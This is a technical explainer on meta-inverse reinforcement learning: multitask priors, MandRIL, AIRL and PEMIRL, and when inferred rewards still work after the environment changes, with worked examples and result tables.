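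Gleave and Habryka tested the method on a 9 × 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver cells, with some walls. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. The three tasks shared this map and the same scores for dirt, grass and lava. Task A gave 1 point for silver and nothing for gold, task B did the reverse, and task A+B gave 1 point for either. The learner didn't know what each cell contained, so it had to infer a separate score for each one.

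For each test, the multitask method received 1,000 demonstrations of each of the other two tasks and between 0 and 100 of the target task. With two target demonstrations, it found a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and in the best run it needed only one. IRL on the target task alone needed 50 or more even in its best run, and several runs still had negative returns after 100 demonstrations.

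The earlier tasks therefore saved the learner dozens of demonstrations of the target task, though they required 2,000 of their own. They also had a lot in common with the target. Because the map never changed, the learner could already infer where the lava was from the 2,000 demonstrations, and needed the new one only to infer which precious metals the demonstrator wanted.

The new demonstration was still necessary, because every method failed on A and B without one from the target task. For example, averaging the true rewards of B and A+B makes gold worth 1 and silver 0.5, but gold is worth nothing in task A. Task A+B was easier because a policy that is optimal for A or B is also nearly optimal for A+B.

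The results also depended on the strength of the prior, λ, which Gleave and Habryka set to 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With few demonstrations, results varied widely between runs for both the weakest and the strongest prior. Gleave and Habryka suspect that the strongest prior made the learner too sensitive to the particular demonstrations it had seen of the other tasks. By 20 demonstrations, all three values gave near-optimal policies. The main comparison used λ = 0.1, which did best in this trial on the same three tasks. Someone with one demonstration of a new task would have to choose λ another way, for instance by testing values on held-out earlier tasks.

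### Learning a reward that adapts quickly

Pulling weights together makes sense if each weight has a fixed meaning, such as the score of a particular cell. In a neural network, a small change to some weights can alter the reward a great deal, while a large change to others barely affects it, so two networks with similar weights can have very different rewards.

Xu and colleagues instead use the earlier tasks to find good starting weights for the network. Their method, MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), trains a reward network with weights θ as follows.

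1. Choose an earlier task and a few of its demonstrations. Compute the maximum-entropy policy for the current reward and how often it would visit each state.
2. Compare those visits with the demonstrator's. Take a gradient step that raises the reward where the demonstrator went more often than the policy, and lowers it where the demonstrator went less often. This *inner step* gives adapted weights φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ), where L_train is the IRL loss on these demonstrations and α is the step size.
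3. Measure the loss L_test(φ) of the adapted reward on other demonstrations of the same task.
4. Adjust the starting weights θ to reduce this *outer loss*, then repeat with more tasks.

Over all the earlier tasks, the learner is looking for

min over θ of ∑ᵢ L_testᵢ( θ − α∇L_trainᵢ(θ) )

When a new task arrives, the learner starts from the θ it learned and repeats only the first two steps, using the new demonstrations. It can take more inner steps than it did in training. Xu and colleagues found that performance kept improving for up to 20 inner steps.

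The fourth step is the hardest because the learner has to know how a change in θ affects φ. In the two rooms, let θ again be the difference between the rewards, and start from θ = 0. The maximum-entropy policy goes left half the time, and the demonstrator goes left in the only demonstration. The gap in visits is 0.5, so an inner step with α = 1 gives φ = 0.5. If θ starts at 0.1 instead, the policy already goes left 52.5% of the time, so the inner step shrinks to 0.475 and φ is 0.575. Raising the initial θ by 0.1 therefore raises φ by only 0.075.

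In a larger environment, the learner has to make the same correction by differentiating through the solution to the planning problem. Changing the weights changes the reward, which changes the best policy, which changes how often each state is visited. The formula that Xu and colleagues derive includes the effect of a state's reward on visits to that state but omits its effect on visits to other states, such as those on the way to it.

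The starting weights determine both the reward before adaptation and how far a demonstration moves it. Suppose a network computes a reward as the product u × v of two weights, and u starts at 0. The reward starts at zero whether v is 1 or 3, but one inner step on the same demonstration moves it nine times as far when v is 3 as when v is 1. MandRIL's outer loss can therefore favour starting weights that make the reward respond more in the ways that tasks differ than in the ways they are alike.

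Xu and colleagues interpret this as learning an approximate Gaussian prior centred on θ. A few gradient steps can't move the weights far from θ, so they act much like a penalty on distance from it. For a single weight and a quadratic loss with curvature h, one inner step moves the weight a fraction αh of the way from θ to the value that fits the demonstrations best. A Gaussian prior with strength λ moves it a fraction h / (h + λ) of the way. These are equal when λ = 1/α − h. With h = 0.25 and α = 1, the equivalent λ is 0.75, and both move the weight a quarter of the way. Twenty steps would cover more than 99% of the distance, so taking more steps amounts to using a weaker prior.

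If the demonstrations contain no information about some combination of weights, the loss is flat in that direction and the inner steps do not change that combination, so its value comes entirely from the earlier tasks. Xu and colleagues caution that the match with a Gaussian prior is exact only for a quadratic loss and is a coarse approximation for a deep network.

### Sprites and houses

The gridworld had one map and a separate score for each cell. Xu and colleagues wanted rewards that depend on what a place looks like, so that the learner could still use them after objects had moved. In their first test, SpriteWorld, the learner sees an aerial image of a landscape with three objects from the game StarCraft, one of which is the goal and two of which are obstacles. The penalty is 2 points for crossing grass, 1 for dirt and 8 for an obstacle. After meta-training on 1,000 tasks, the learner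 received demonstrations of a new task with the objects in one arrangement, and Xu and colleagues measured its suboptimality with the same objects in another.

MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, including on tasks with objects that had not appeared in meta-training, though there were only five such objects. The next best method, training a new network from scratch, matched it at about 20 demonstrations. Two other meta-learning methods took the demonstrations as an extra input and had to learn how to use them. They did well in the arrangement where the demonstrations were given but poorly in a new one, because they had fitted the path and missed the visual cues that explained it.

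The second test used simulated houses from the SUNCG dataset. In some tasks an agent had to go to an object or a room, and in others it had to pick up an object and take it somewhere. The reward network took as input an image from the agent's viewpoint, with each point labeled by object type. There were 1,004 tasks for meta-training, 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 in unseen houses. Each new task came with five demonstrations, so this test did not measure learning from a single demonstration.

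| Method | Success on new tasks in familiar houses | Success in unseen houses |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| IRL after ordinary pretraining | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| IRL from scratch | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| MandRIL before adapting to the new task | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| MandRIL | 77.3% | 82.6% |

As in the gridworld, the prior alone was not enough. Before it used the demonstrations, MandRIL succeeded on only about a fifth of new tasks in familiar houses. After adaptation, it outperformed IRL from scratch most on tasks that involved picking up and moving objects. In familiar houses, it succeeded on 52.3% of these tasks, while IRL from scratch succeeded on 42.4%. On the simpler navigation tasks, the success rates were 90.7% and 87.9%.

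These breakdowns don't quite match the totals. The other methods' results imply that about half of the tasks in familiar houses were navigation tasks. With that mix, MandRIL's total would be about 72%, not 77.3%. The same calculation for unseen houses gives about 80% instead of 82.6%. MandRIL would still be ahead of IRL from scratch, but by about 6 percentage points in familiar houses and 3 in unseen houses, rather than 12 and 6.

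### Why ordinary pretraining did worse than none

Ordinary pretraining hurt performance, which is the most surprising result in the table. This method also learned from the earlier tasks and then adapted to the new demonstrations, but its pretraining followed the average gradient across tasks, fitting one reward to all of them as well as possible before any adaptation. It scored 4.6 percentage points below IRL from scratch in familiar houses and 3.2 points below in unseen ones. In SpriteWorld, pretraining on all the tasks was also worse than starting from random weights, while pretraining on a single task made little difference. Researchers call it *negative transfer* when experience with other tasks makes a learner worse at a new one.

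The design of SpriteWorld may explain this. In every task, one object is the goal and two are obstacles, so on average an object is something to avoid. A network that has learned to avoid objects has to unlearn this for the goal of each new task. MandRIL's outer loss evaluates the reward only after adaptation, so it doesn't favor learning the average. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but the comparison shows that the benefit came from how MandRIL used the earlier tasks, since ordinary pretraining had access to them too.

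Gleave and Habryka saw a similar problem when they fitted one reward to the demonstrations of all three gridworld tasks. The reward worked for A+B but never achieved a positive return on either A or B, even in the best of five runs. More recently, Tran and colleagues found that pooling all agents' demonstrations as if the agents had the same reward gave poor results in all three of their test environments. The pooled data covered more states, but the learner could no longer tell the agents' rewards apart. A useful prior has to represent how tasks vary as well as what they have in common.

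### What the learner needs besides demonstrations

Gleave and Habryka's regularised method and MandRIL both calculate the maximum-entropy policy by working through every state, so they need a finite set of states and known dynamics. A grid or a simulated house divided into cells meets these conditions, but a real robot arm moves continuously, and its designers may not know the friction of every table. Gleave and Habryka also tried a version that estimates the policy from simulated experience, with mixed results on a task where a car must climb one of two hills.

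Knowing the dynamics can itself be a considerable advantage. In the SUNCG experiments, even IRL from scratch had access to every view in the house, more than 2,000 images on average, while the five demonstrations passed through only some of them. This helps explain why it did so much better than behavioural cloning, which learned only from the demonstrations.

Tran and colleagues relax part of this requirement by estimating rewards from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment where the demonstrations took place. They still need to know a new environment's dynamics to predict behaviour in it.

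The earlier environments may also be unavailable. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that someone may have recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms but be unable to recreate the rooms. Their method needs only demonstrations from the earlier tasks, and the agent practises in the new task's environment. The method trains a network to predict whether an action belongs to the same task as a given demonstration, and uses the prediction as a reward.

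That signal gives little guidance once the robot has strayed from what the demonstrator did. Liu and Zhang therefore add a bonus for moving closer to the demonstrator's states. The bonus is the estimated number of steps to those states before the move minus the estimated number after it. Without discounting, this is potential shaping, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In maze navigation, block stacking and robot manipulation, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best alternative for each task. It learned from a few demonstrations of each new task, with varying object positions and starting poses.

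All of these methods also need someone to sort the earlier demonstrations by task. MandRIL, for example, adapts to some demonstrations and is evaluated on others, which only makes sense if both sets have the same goal. If someone pushes mugs to many places and nobody records which pushes shared a target, the learner has to infer the grouping itself, as Yu and colleagues' PEMIRL does.

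## How can a reward be inferred from one demonstration without task labels?

PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning) infers tasks and their rewards together from demonstrations that are not sorted by task. Yu and colleagues, who published the method in 2019, claim that a learner can "infer robust rewards for new, structurally-similar tasks from a single demonstration". PEMIRL builds on adversarial IRL, which learns one reward for one task.

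### Training a reward against a policy

After each change to the reward, MandRIL plans through every state to compute its model's predictions of the demonstrator's behaviour. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces AIRL, which avoids most of this computation by keeping one policy and improving it a little after each change to the reward. AIRL uses the policy's trajectories in place of the model's predictions, so it has to practise in the environment but doesn't need a list of states or a formula for the dynamics.

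The word "adversarial" comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another, the *discriminator*, learns to tell them from the real thing. In AIRL the policy produces the imitations. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator, using the formula

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) )

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The learner already has this probability, so it only has to learn f.

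Training alternates between the two networks. The policy acts in the environment, and the learner adjusts f so that D separates the policy's actions from the demonstrator's more accurately. The policy then improves, by any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the reward

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The right-hand side is f plus a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes. Averaged over trajectories, that bonus is the entropy bonus of a maximum-entropy demonstrator, so the policy learns to behave like a demonstrator whose reward is f.

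In the two rooms, the demonstrator goes left 73% of the time. If the policy still goes left half the time, the best discriminator assigns "left" a 59% probability of having come from the demonstrator and "right" a 35% probability. The policy's rewards are then 0.38 for "left" and −0.62 for "right", so it shifts towards "left". Once it also goes left 73% of the time, both probabilities are 50%, both rewards are zero and training stops.

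Once the policy matches the demonstrator, an ordinary discriminator outputs 50% for everything, so it is useless as a reward. This happens in GAIL, an earlier adversarial method that aims only to imitate. In AIRL, the discriminator's output D can equal one half only if exp f equals the policy's probability of the action, so f still records which actions the demonstrator prefers.

Fu and colleagues also tried a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories, as an earlier theoretical proposal had suggested, but the estimates were too noisy. With 50 demonstrations from the simulated ant, that version scored 460.6, compared with 1,238.6 for AIRL, 1,358.7 for GAIL and 1,537.9 for the demonstrator. For plain imitation, AIRL did about as well as GAIL and also produced a reward.

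### Separating the reward from the shaping

The f that AIRL learns in this way is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. In the two rooms, it is the reward that favours the demonstrator's action, which is wrong after the swap. Fu and colleagues saw the same failure in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. After they changed the dynamics, a policy trained on this reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

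Their remedy was to build f from two smaller functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the state and serves as the inferred reward. The other two terms in f are potential shaping, with h as the potential. For the discriminator, f has to match the demonstrator's action probabilities, and h makes this possible without requiring g to match them too.

In the two rooms, f has to be −0.31 for "left" and −1.31 for "right". Let g be 1 for room L and 0 elsewhere, and let h be 1.31 at the start, 1 in L and 0 in R. Then f is 0 + 1 − 1.31 = −0.31 for "left" and 0 + 0 − 1.31 = −1.31 for "right". The learner keeps g and can discard h. After the swap, g is still 1 for room L, so the best action is "right".

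Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are suitably linked. In the random 16-state environments, g recovered the true reward, and policies trained on it were optimal under the new dynamics.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, AIRL with an unrestricted reward scored 1,839.8, slightly above the demonstrator's 1,811.2, while the state-only version scored 891.9. The environment hadn't changed, so the unrestricted reward had no disadvantage.

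### A code for each task

AIRL assumes that all the demonstrations share one reward. PEMIRL instead gives each demonstration a *context variable* m, a short list of numbers that represents the task. Three neural networks use m.

- The inference network q(m|τ) reads a whole demonstration τ and gives a probability distribution over its context.
- The reward network f(s, a, m) scores an action in a state, given the context.
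- The policy π(a|s, m) chooses actions, given the context.

The numbers in m have no predefined meaning. A target on the left of the table could have the code 0.7 or −3, as long as all three networks use the same code. For each m, the demonstrator is described by the usual maximum-entropy model with reward f.

When the learner receives a demonstration of a new task, it passes the demonstration through q and holds the resulting context m̂ fixed. The inferred reward for the new task is f(s, a, m̂). MandRIL adjusts the weights of its reward network at this point, but PEMIRL changes no weights. PEMIRL can therefore represent what is specific to a new task only through m, and its networks must already have learned during meta-training how rewards vary with m.

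Yu and colleagues split the reward in the same way as AIRL, with the context added to both parts:

f(s, a, s′, m) = r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m)

In a changed environment, a learner can retrain on r alone or on all of f, because the shaping terms in f don't change which policy is best once they are recomputed for the new dynamics.

### Why the reward might ignore the code

Adding m to the networks doesn't ensure that they use it. Suppose half of the demonstrators in the two rooms want to reach L and half want to reach R. Each reaches their preferred room 73% of the time, so half of all the demonstrations go left. A reward that ignores m and values both rooms equally also predicts that half go left. The learner could settle on this reward, in which case m would carry no information.

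Yu and colleagues therefore reward the learner for *mutual information* between contexts and trajectories, which measures how much seeing a trajectory reduces uncertainty about its context. Calculating it exactly would require the true probability of each context m given a trajectory τ. They estimate that probability with q and maximise the average of log q(m|τ) over trajectories that the model generates for known contexts.

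With two equally likely contexts and a reward that ignores m, trajectories carry no information about the context. The optimal q then assigns each context 50%, for an average log probability of −0.69. If the preferred room is worth 1 more than the other in each context, the average rises to −0.58, and if it is worth 5 more, to −0.04. The extra term therefore favours rewards under which different contexts lead to visibly different behaviour.

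The full objective combines this term with the fit to the demonstrations. The learner chooses the reward and inference networks to maximise

−E[ KL( p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_f(τ|m) ) ] + λ E[ log q(m|τ) ]

In the first term, p_E is the distribution of the demonstrators' trajectories for a given context, and p_f is the distribution that the reward predicts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ and is zero only when they are equal. The second term is the estimate of mutual information, averaged over contexts and trajectories sampled from p_f for those contexts. Yu and colleagues set its weight λ to 0.1 in all their experiments.

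When several explanations fit the demonstrations equally well, the objective determines which one is inferred. In the two-room example, the pooled recordings fit a population of indifferent demonstrators as well as they fit two groups with opposite preferences of any strength. The mutual-information term makes the method infer two sharply opposed groups, whether or not they exist.

Longer demonstrations can provide evidence about the groups. If each recording contained five separate choices between the rooms, an indifferent demonstrator would make the same choice all five times in about 6% of recordings. With two groups, each of whose preferred room has a reward 1 higher than the other room, this would happen in about 21% of recordings. A demonstrator who pushes a mug steadily towards one spot provides similar evidence, because each later push can be checked against what the earlier ones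 suggested.

Even then, the objective doesn't require m to describe the goal. If half of the demonstrators approached the mug from the left and half from the right, m could encode the side of approach as well as the target, and the reward could favour one side. Yu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by generating the demonstrations with policies trained on each task's true reward. Recordings of people would vary more in style.

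### The training loop

PEMIRL trains all three networks together by repeating the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of unlabelled demonstrations and use q to infer a context for each.
2. Run the policy with each of these contexts, holding the context fixed for the whole trajectory.
3. Train q to recover the context from the policy's trajectory.
4. Adjust the reward network to make the policy's trajectories easier to identify by context. Also adjust it so that the discriminator better separates the policy's actions from those in another batch of demonstrations, whose contexts again come from q.
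5. Improve the policy so that the discriminator more often mistakes its actions for the demonstrator's.

The third step makes task labels unnecessary. The learner chooses the context for each run of the policy, so it can use that context as the label when it trains q. It then applies the trained q to the unlabelled demonstrations.

This works only if the policy's trajectories resemble the demonstrations, which they don't at the start of training. Yu and colleagues therefore start with an inference network, q, already trained by an imitation method, so it can extract some information about the task from the outset. They also give the policy a small incentive, with a weight of 0.01, to copy demonstrated actions. To keep the discriminator from fitting only the policy's latest behaviour, they also train it on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

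The fourth step requires trajectories drawn from the distribution that the current reward defines. Yu and colleagues prove that a fully trained policy generates such trajectories. Their proof assumes the policy is trained on AIRL's full reward, f − log π, but the algorithm as printed trains it to maximise log D alone. In practice, the learner uses trajectories from a policy that is still improving, so their distribution is only approximately correct.

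The lemma also assumes deterministic dynamics, as a reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper pointed out. When outcomes are partly random, the formula for p_f makes lucky outcomes too probable, and even a perfectly trained policy cannot reproduce those probabilities.

### New tasks in the original environment

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated domains. In the point maze, a moving point has to get around a barrier to reach a target. In the sweeper domain, a robot arm sweeps an object to a target. The other two domains use the ant and the mug-pushing robot. The maze, sweeper and mug domains each had 100 tasks for meta-training, with new targets for testing. The learner received one demonstration of each test task.

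The experiments compared PEMIRL with AIRL, Meta-IL and Meta-InfoGAIL. AIRL was trained on all the demonstrations without a context. Meta-IL infers a context from the demonstration and trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions given that context. Meta-InfoGAIL also imitates with a context, but trains its policy against a discriminator. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Method | Point maze | Ant | Sweeper | Mug pushing |
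|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | −51.4 | −55.7 | −259.7 | −106.9 |
| AIRL without context | −18.2 | 127.6 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Meta-IL | −6.7 | 218.5 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | 871.9 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846.2 | −74.2 | −27.2 |
| Demonstrator | −5.2 | 968.8 | −50.9 | −23.4 |

PEMIRL closed 88% to 95% of the gap between the scores of random movement and the demonstrator, but the better of the two imitation methods did about as well in three of the four domains. In the maze, PEMIRL scored −7.37 (standard deviation 1.02), slightly worse than Meta-IL's −6.68 (standard deviation 1.51). PEMIRL was ahead by more than the spread between runs only on the sweeper.

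This is unsurprising, because these tests don't use the inferred reward. The learner infers the context and runs its existing policy without retraining. The scores show that q can identify the task from one demonstration and the policy can act on the result. An imitation method with a context needs to do the same two things.

AIRL did poorly because it has no context. It learned a reward and a policy that averaged over the tasks, and on the ant the tasks were to walk in opposite directions. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), which applies PEMIRL to ship voyages in the Arctic, recommends comparing PEMIRL with AIRL because AIRL is PEMIRL without a context. The usual comparison, with a simpler maximum-entropy method whose reward is a weighted sum of features, doesn't separate the effect of the context from the effect of a more flexible reward. On the shipping data, those two effects had opposite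 signs.

### The same tasks after the environment changes

PEMIRL's advantage appears in the tests where Yu and colleagues changed the dynamics after the demonstration but kept the goal the same. In one test, they moved the barrier in the maze from left to right. In the other, they shortened and disabled the ant's two front legs, so it needed a very different gait. Both tests come from Fu and colleagues, who had used them for single tasks.

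| What the learner used after the change | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL's policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL's policy | −29.4 | −51.1 |
| PEMIRL's policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| Retraining on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| Retraining on Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| Retraining on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

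The policies failed because they repeated what had worked before. In Yu and colleagues' videos, the point controlled by Meta-IL gets stuck at the wall, and the ant it controls fails to walk in the demonstrated direction. An ant retrained on PEMIRL's reward turns to face that direction and moves forward on its two working legs, a behavior that no demonstration had shown.

PEMIRL's own policy did no better than the other two policies, although it was trained together with the reward. The gain therefore came from retraining with the inferred reward. Retraining on the other two methods' signals also failed. AIRL's reward was an average over tasks, and Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator had drifted towards giving the same output for every input, as GAIL's does.

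On the ant, PEMIRL reached 46% of the expert's score, but the single demonstration may not be the reason. Fu and colleagues trained ordinary AIRL to make an ant run forwards, then disabled two of its legs and retrained it on the inferred reward. It scored 130.3, which is 41% of the 315.5 reached by training on the true reward. The experiments differ in their details, but the similar shortfalls suggest that PEMIRL lost little by having to infer the direction from one demonstration. The rest of the loss probably comes from the adversarial method itself or from the difficulty of learning to walk on two legs.

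### What happens without the mutual-information term

A reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper doubted that the mutual-information term was necessary. The reviewer argued that the discriminator can make the policy's job harder by using the context, and that the policy would then have to use it too. The reviewer also asked about random dynamics and the effect of giving the context the wrong number of dimensions. The published supplement reports a test of each point.

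Without the mutual-information term, the average return fell from −14.13 to −39.24, which is lower than any score in the table for the maze with the moved barrier, including those of policies that ran straight into the barrier. The reviewer's argument may hold for an ideal discriminator, but the term made a large difference in this experiment, which covers only one domain.

To test random dynamics, Yu and colleagues added randomness with a standard deviation of 1 cm to each movement in the maze. PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL −30.58. PEMIRL therefore still worked with mild randomness, which the lemma's assumptions exclude. This test doesn't show how well it would work when success often depends on luck.

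The full method scored −14.13 in the test of the mutual-information term but −9.04 in the main results for the same environment. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but context size may help explain it. In the test of context sizes, the method scored −10.58 with one number in the context, −14.13 with three and −15.41 with five. The score for three numbers and its standard deviation of 1.21 match those in the mutual-information test, so that test evidently used a context of three numbers.

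The reviewer guessed that the main experiment used a context of two numbers, because a target in a flat maze has two coordinates. If so, adding an unnecessary third number raised the gap to the expert from about 3.7 to 8.8. Yu and colleagues describe PEMIRL as robust to the size of the context, and it beat the alternatives at all three sizes. But someone with unlabelled recordings wouldn't know how many numbers the tasks require, and a context that is too large can also encode details of the demonstration other than the goal.

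### How new the new tasks were

The claim about single demonstrations covers a new task in a changed environment, and only the maze experiment tests both together. The ant had only two tasks, and both appeared in meta-training. A reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper concluded that the ant required no generalisation. Yu and colleagues tested the sweeper and mug domains on unseen targets but didn't change the dynamics. The scripts listed with their released code also cover only the maze.

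The same reviewer worried that the test targets in the other domains were probably close to some of the training targets. With 100 training targets in a small area, the learner may mostly have interpolated between rewards it had learned in training. Yu and colleagues didn't report how performance changes with distance from the training targets.

These tasks also make the goal easy to infer from a demonstration. In the maze, sweeper and mug domains, the true reward depends mainly on distances to or from a target, and a successful demonstration ends with the object or the moving point at that target. A programmer who knew this could use closeness to the demonstration's final position as the reward and skip the meta-training. PEMIRL learned the rule from unlabelled recordings, which is an achievement, but the result gives little evidence about goals that don't show in the final state, such as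 keeping a cup upright on the way.

Another reviewer objected to the comparison with imitation because the dynamics never varied during meta-training, so the imitation methods could not learn how behaviour should change when a wall moves. If barriers had been placed randomly during training, a policy with a context might have learned to go around them. The experiments show that PEMIRL's reward can still work after a change that its training never included, but not that retraining on an inferred reward beats imitation when the training data include similar changes.

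Demonstrating in the original environment also limits what the learner can find out. When a demonstrator passes a barrier on its open side, the learner can't tell whether the other side would have been acceptable. PEMIRL treated the other side as acceptable because no reward in the family penalised either side, which was correct in this maze. But a person who had a reason to avoid the other side could have given the same demonstration.

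The reviewer who asked about random dynamics also asked whether several demonstrations of a test task would improve the results, which the published tables don't show. If more demonstrations closed the gap between −9.0 and the expert's −5.4, the cause would be too little data; otherwise it would have to be something else, such as ambiguity in the reward or imperfect retraining.

### What one demonstration doesn't replace

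PEMIRL uses far more experience than the one demonstration of the new task. Meta-training took about 32 million simulated steps in the maze (2 hours on one graphics processor) and 13.8 million for the ant (40 hours). Retraining on the inferred reward after the change took another 5.4 million steps in the maze and 18 million for the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million on the true reward.

Learning with the inferred reward was therefore only 20% to 35% slower than with the true reward, but the learner still had to practise from scratch. At ten actions a second, 18 million steps would take a physical robot about three weeks without a break. The demonstration removes the need to write a reward for the new task, but the practice still has to take place in the changed environment or an accurate simulation of it.

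PEMIRL also needs access to the environments of the earlier tasks, not just recordings, because meta-training runs the policy there and compares its trajectories with the demonstrations. *Generalize and Guide* used PEMIRL as a baseline for robot manipulation, with 18 training tasks. One of them, picking an object out of a hole, often made the simulation and the training unstable, so the researchers had to leave it out for PEMIRL only. They also doubled the width of PEMIRL's networks because a single policy had to learn every task.

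Later methods keep the context variable but relax other assumptions. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the approach to large populations, where each agent's reward can depend on what the others do. It also works without task labels or a model of the dynamics. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the reward, dynamics and starting states all vary between tasks.

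Task labels can be useful even for a method that doesn't require them. In its experiments, *Generalize and Guide* balanced PEMIRL's training data to include enough demonstrations of the task of interest. In an unsorted collection, a task that appears in 1% of the recordings gets about 1% of the training, and correcting this requires finding out which recordings show the task.

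## When does an inferred reward survive a change of environment?

PEMIRL's inferred reward still worked after Yu and colleagues moved the barrier in the maze, even without demonstrations in the altered maze. Two theorems bear on whether to expect this elsewhere. Fu and colleagues proved that a reward inferred in one environment can give the right behaviour in every other. Skalse and Abate proved that a reward can fit a demonstrator perfectly and still fail after an arbitrarily small change to the environment. These results are compatible because they differ in which rewards the learner considers.

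Economists have faced the same problem since the 1970s. Cao and colleagues quote Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of their past decisions can't predict the effect of a new policy. Predicting the new decisions requires knowing what people want.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues call an inferred reward *disentangled* if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. Their theorem assumes that the true reward and every reward the learner considers are state-only. It also assumes that chains of links connect all the states, as in Cao and colleagues' result for state-only rewards. Fu and colleagues call this assumption about links the *decomposability condition*.

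The proof is short if the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose the true reward r and the inferred reward r̂ both explain the demonstrator's policy. Within one environment they can differ only by shaping, so for some function v of the state

r̂(s) − r(s) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the right-hand side can't either. All states that the agent can reach in one step from s must therefore have the same v, so linked states have equal v. Since chains of links connect all the states, v equals a single number c everywhere. The two rewards therefore differ by the constant (1 − γ)c, which is harmless under any dynamics as long as the policy can't change how long the task lasts.

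For AIRL, the same argument shows that the shaping function h equals the demonstrator's value function up to a constant.

A bonus for red and a penalty for blue can go unnoticed in the maze because its compartments alternate between the two colours. If somebody rebuilds the maze so that the mouse can stay put, a policy trained on the altered reward may keep it in a red compartment for no good reason.

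Links are also not enough when outcomes are random. If every action in some state leads to L or R with equal probability, L and R count as linked, but the agent never chooses between them, so its behaviour can't reveal which it prefers. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an environment can meet the decomposability condition and still leave the reward undetermined by more than a constant. It proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead.

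Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that when the true reward is state-only, any inferred reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must be state-only too. Their counterexample resembles the two rooms after the swap, except that the agent returns to the start and chooses again. A policy trained on the shaped reward then makes the wrong choice every time, so its losses grow without limit.

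They tested the restriction on single tasks, with the same two changes of environment that Yu and colleagues later used. The scores are averages over five runs.

| What the learner used after the change | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
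| Whole-trajectory discriminator, reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, restricting AIRL's reward to depend only on the state closed 98% of the gap to the true reward. With the unrestricted reward, the point took its old route, which the barrier now blocked, and scored about the same as a copied policy. On the ant, the restriction closed about half the gap. The restriction made no real difference to the whole-trajectory method, which had learned poor rewards even for the original tasks.

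### Why a tiny change can be enough

Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. Two rewards can then differ but still give each action the same average reward, so the demonstrator behaves the same way under both. This kind of difference is called S′-redistribution. They proved that, under any of the standard demonstrator models, demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee an optimal policy in another, even if the dynamics differ in only one state and only slightly.

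Their construction works on a slippery floor. Suppose "left" leads to room L 90% of the time and to R 10% of the time, and "right" does the reverse. The true reward is 1 for landing in L and 0 for landing in R, so "left" is worth 0.9 on average and "right" 0.1. Now suppose the inferred reward for "left" is 19.9 for landing in L and −170.1 for landing in R, while the rewards for "right" are correct. The average for "left" is still

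0.9 × 19.9 − 0.1 × 170.1 = 0.9

so no demonstration on this floor can expose the error. If wear makes "left" slip 11% of the time instead of 10%, its average under the inferred reward becomes

0.89 × 19.9 − 0.11 × 170.1 = −1

A policy trained on this reward goes right and gets a true reward of 0.1 on average, when it could have had 0.89.

The same construction works for any action whose outcome probabilities change. The adversary can choose rewards for the outcomes so that their average under the old probabilities equals the old value and their average under the new probabilities equals any chosen number. These two linear equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The construction still works when the dynamics change less, but it requires more extreme rewards.

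Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards called STARC to measure how wrong an inferred reward can be after the environment changes. STARC ignores differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies, such as shaping and scale, and ranges from 0 for identical rankings to a maximum of 1. For any demonstrator policy, there are pairs of rewards that both explain the policy but whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1.

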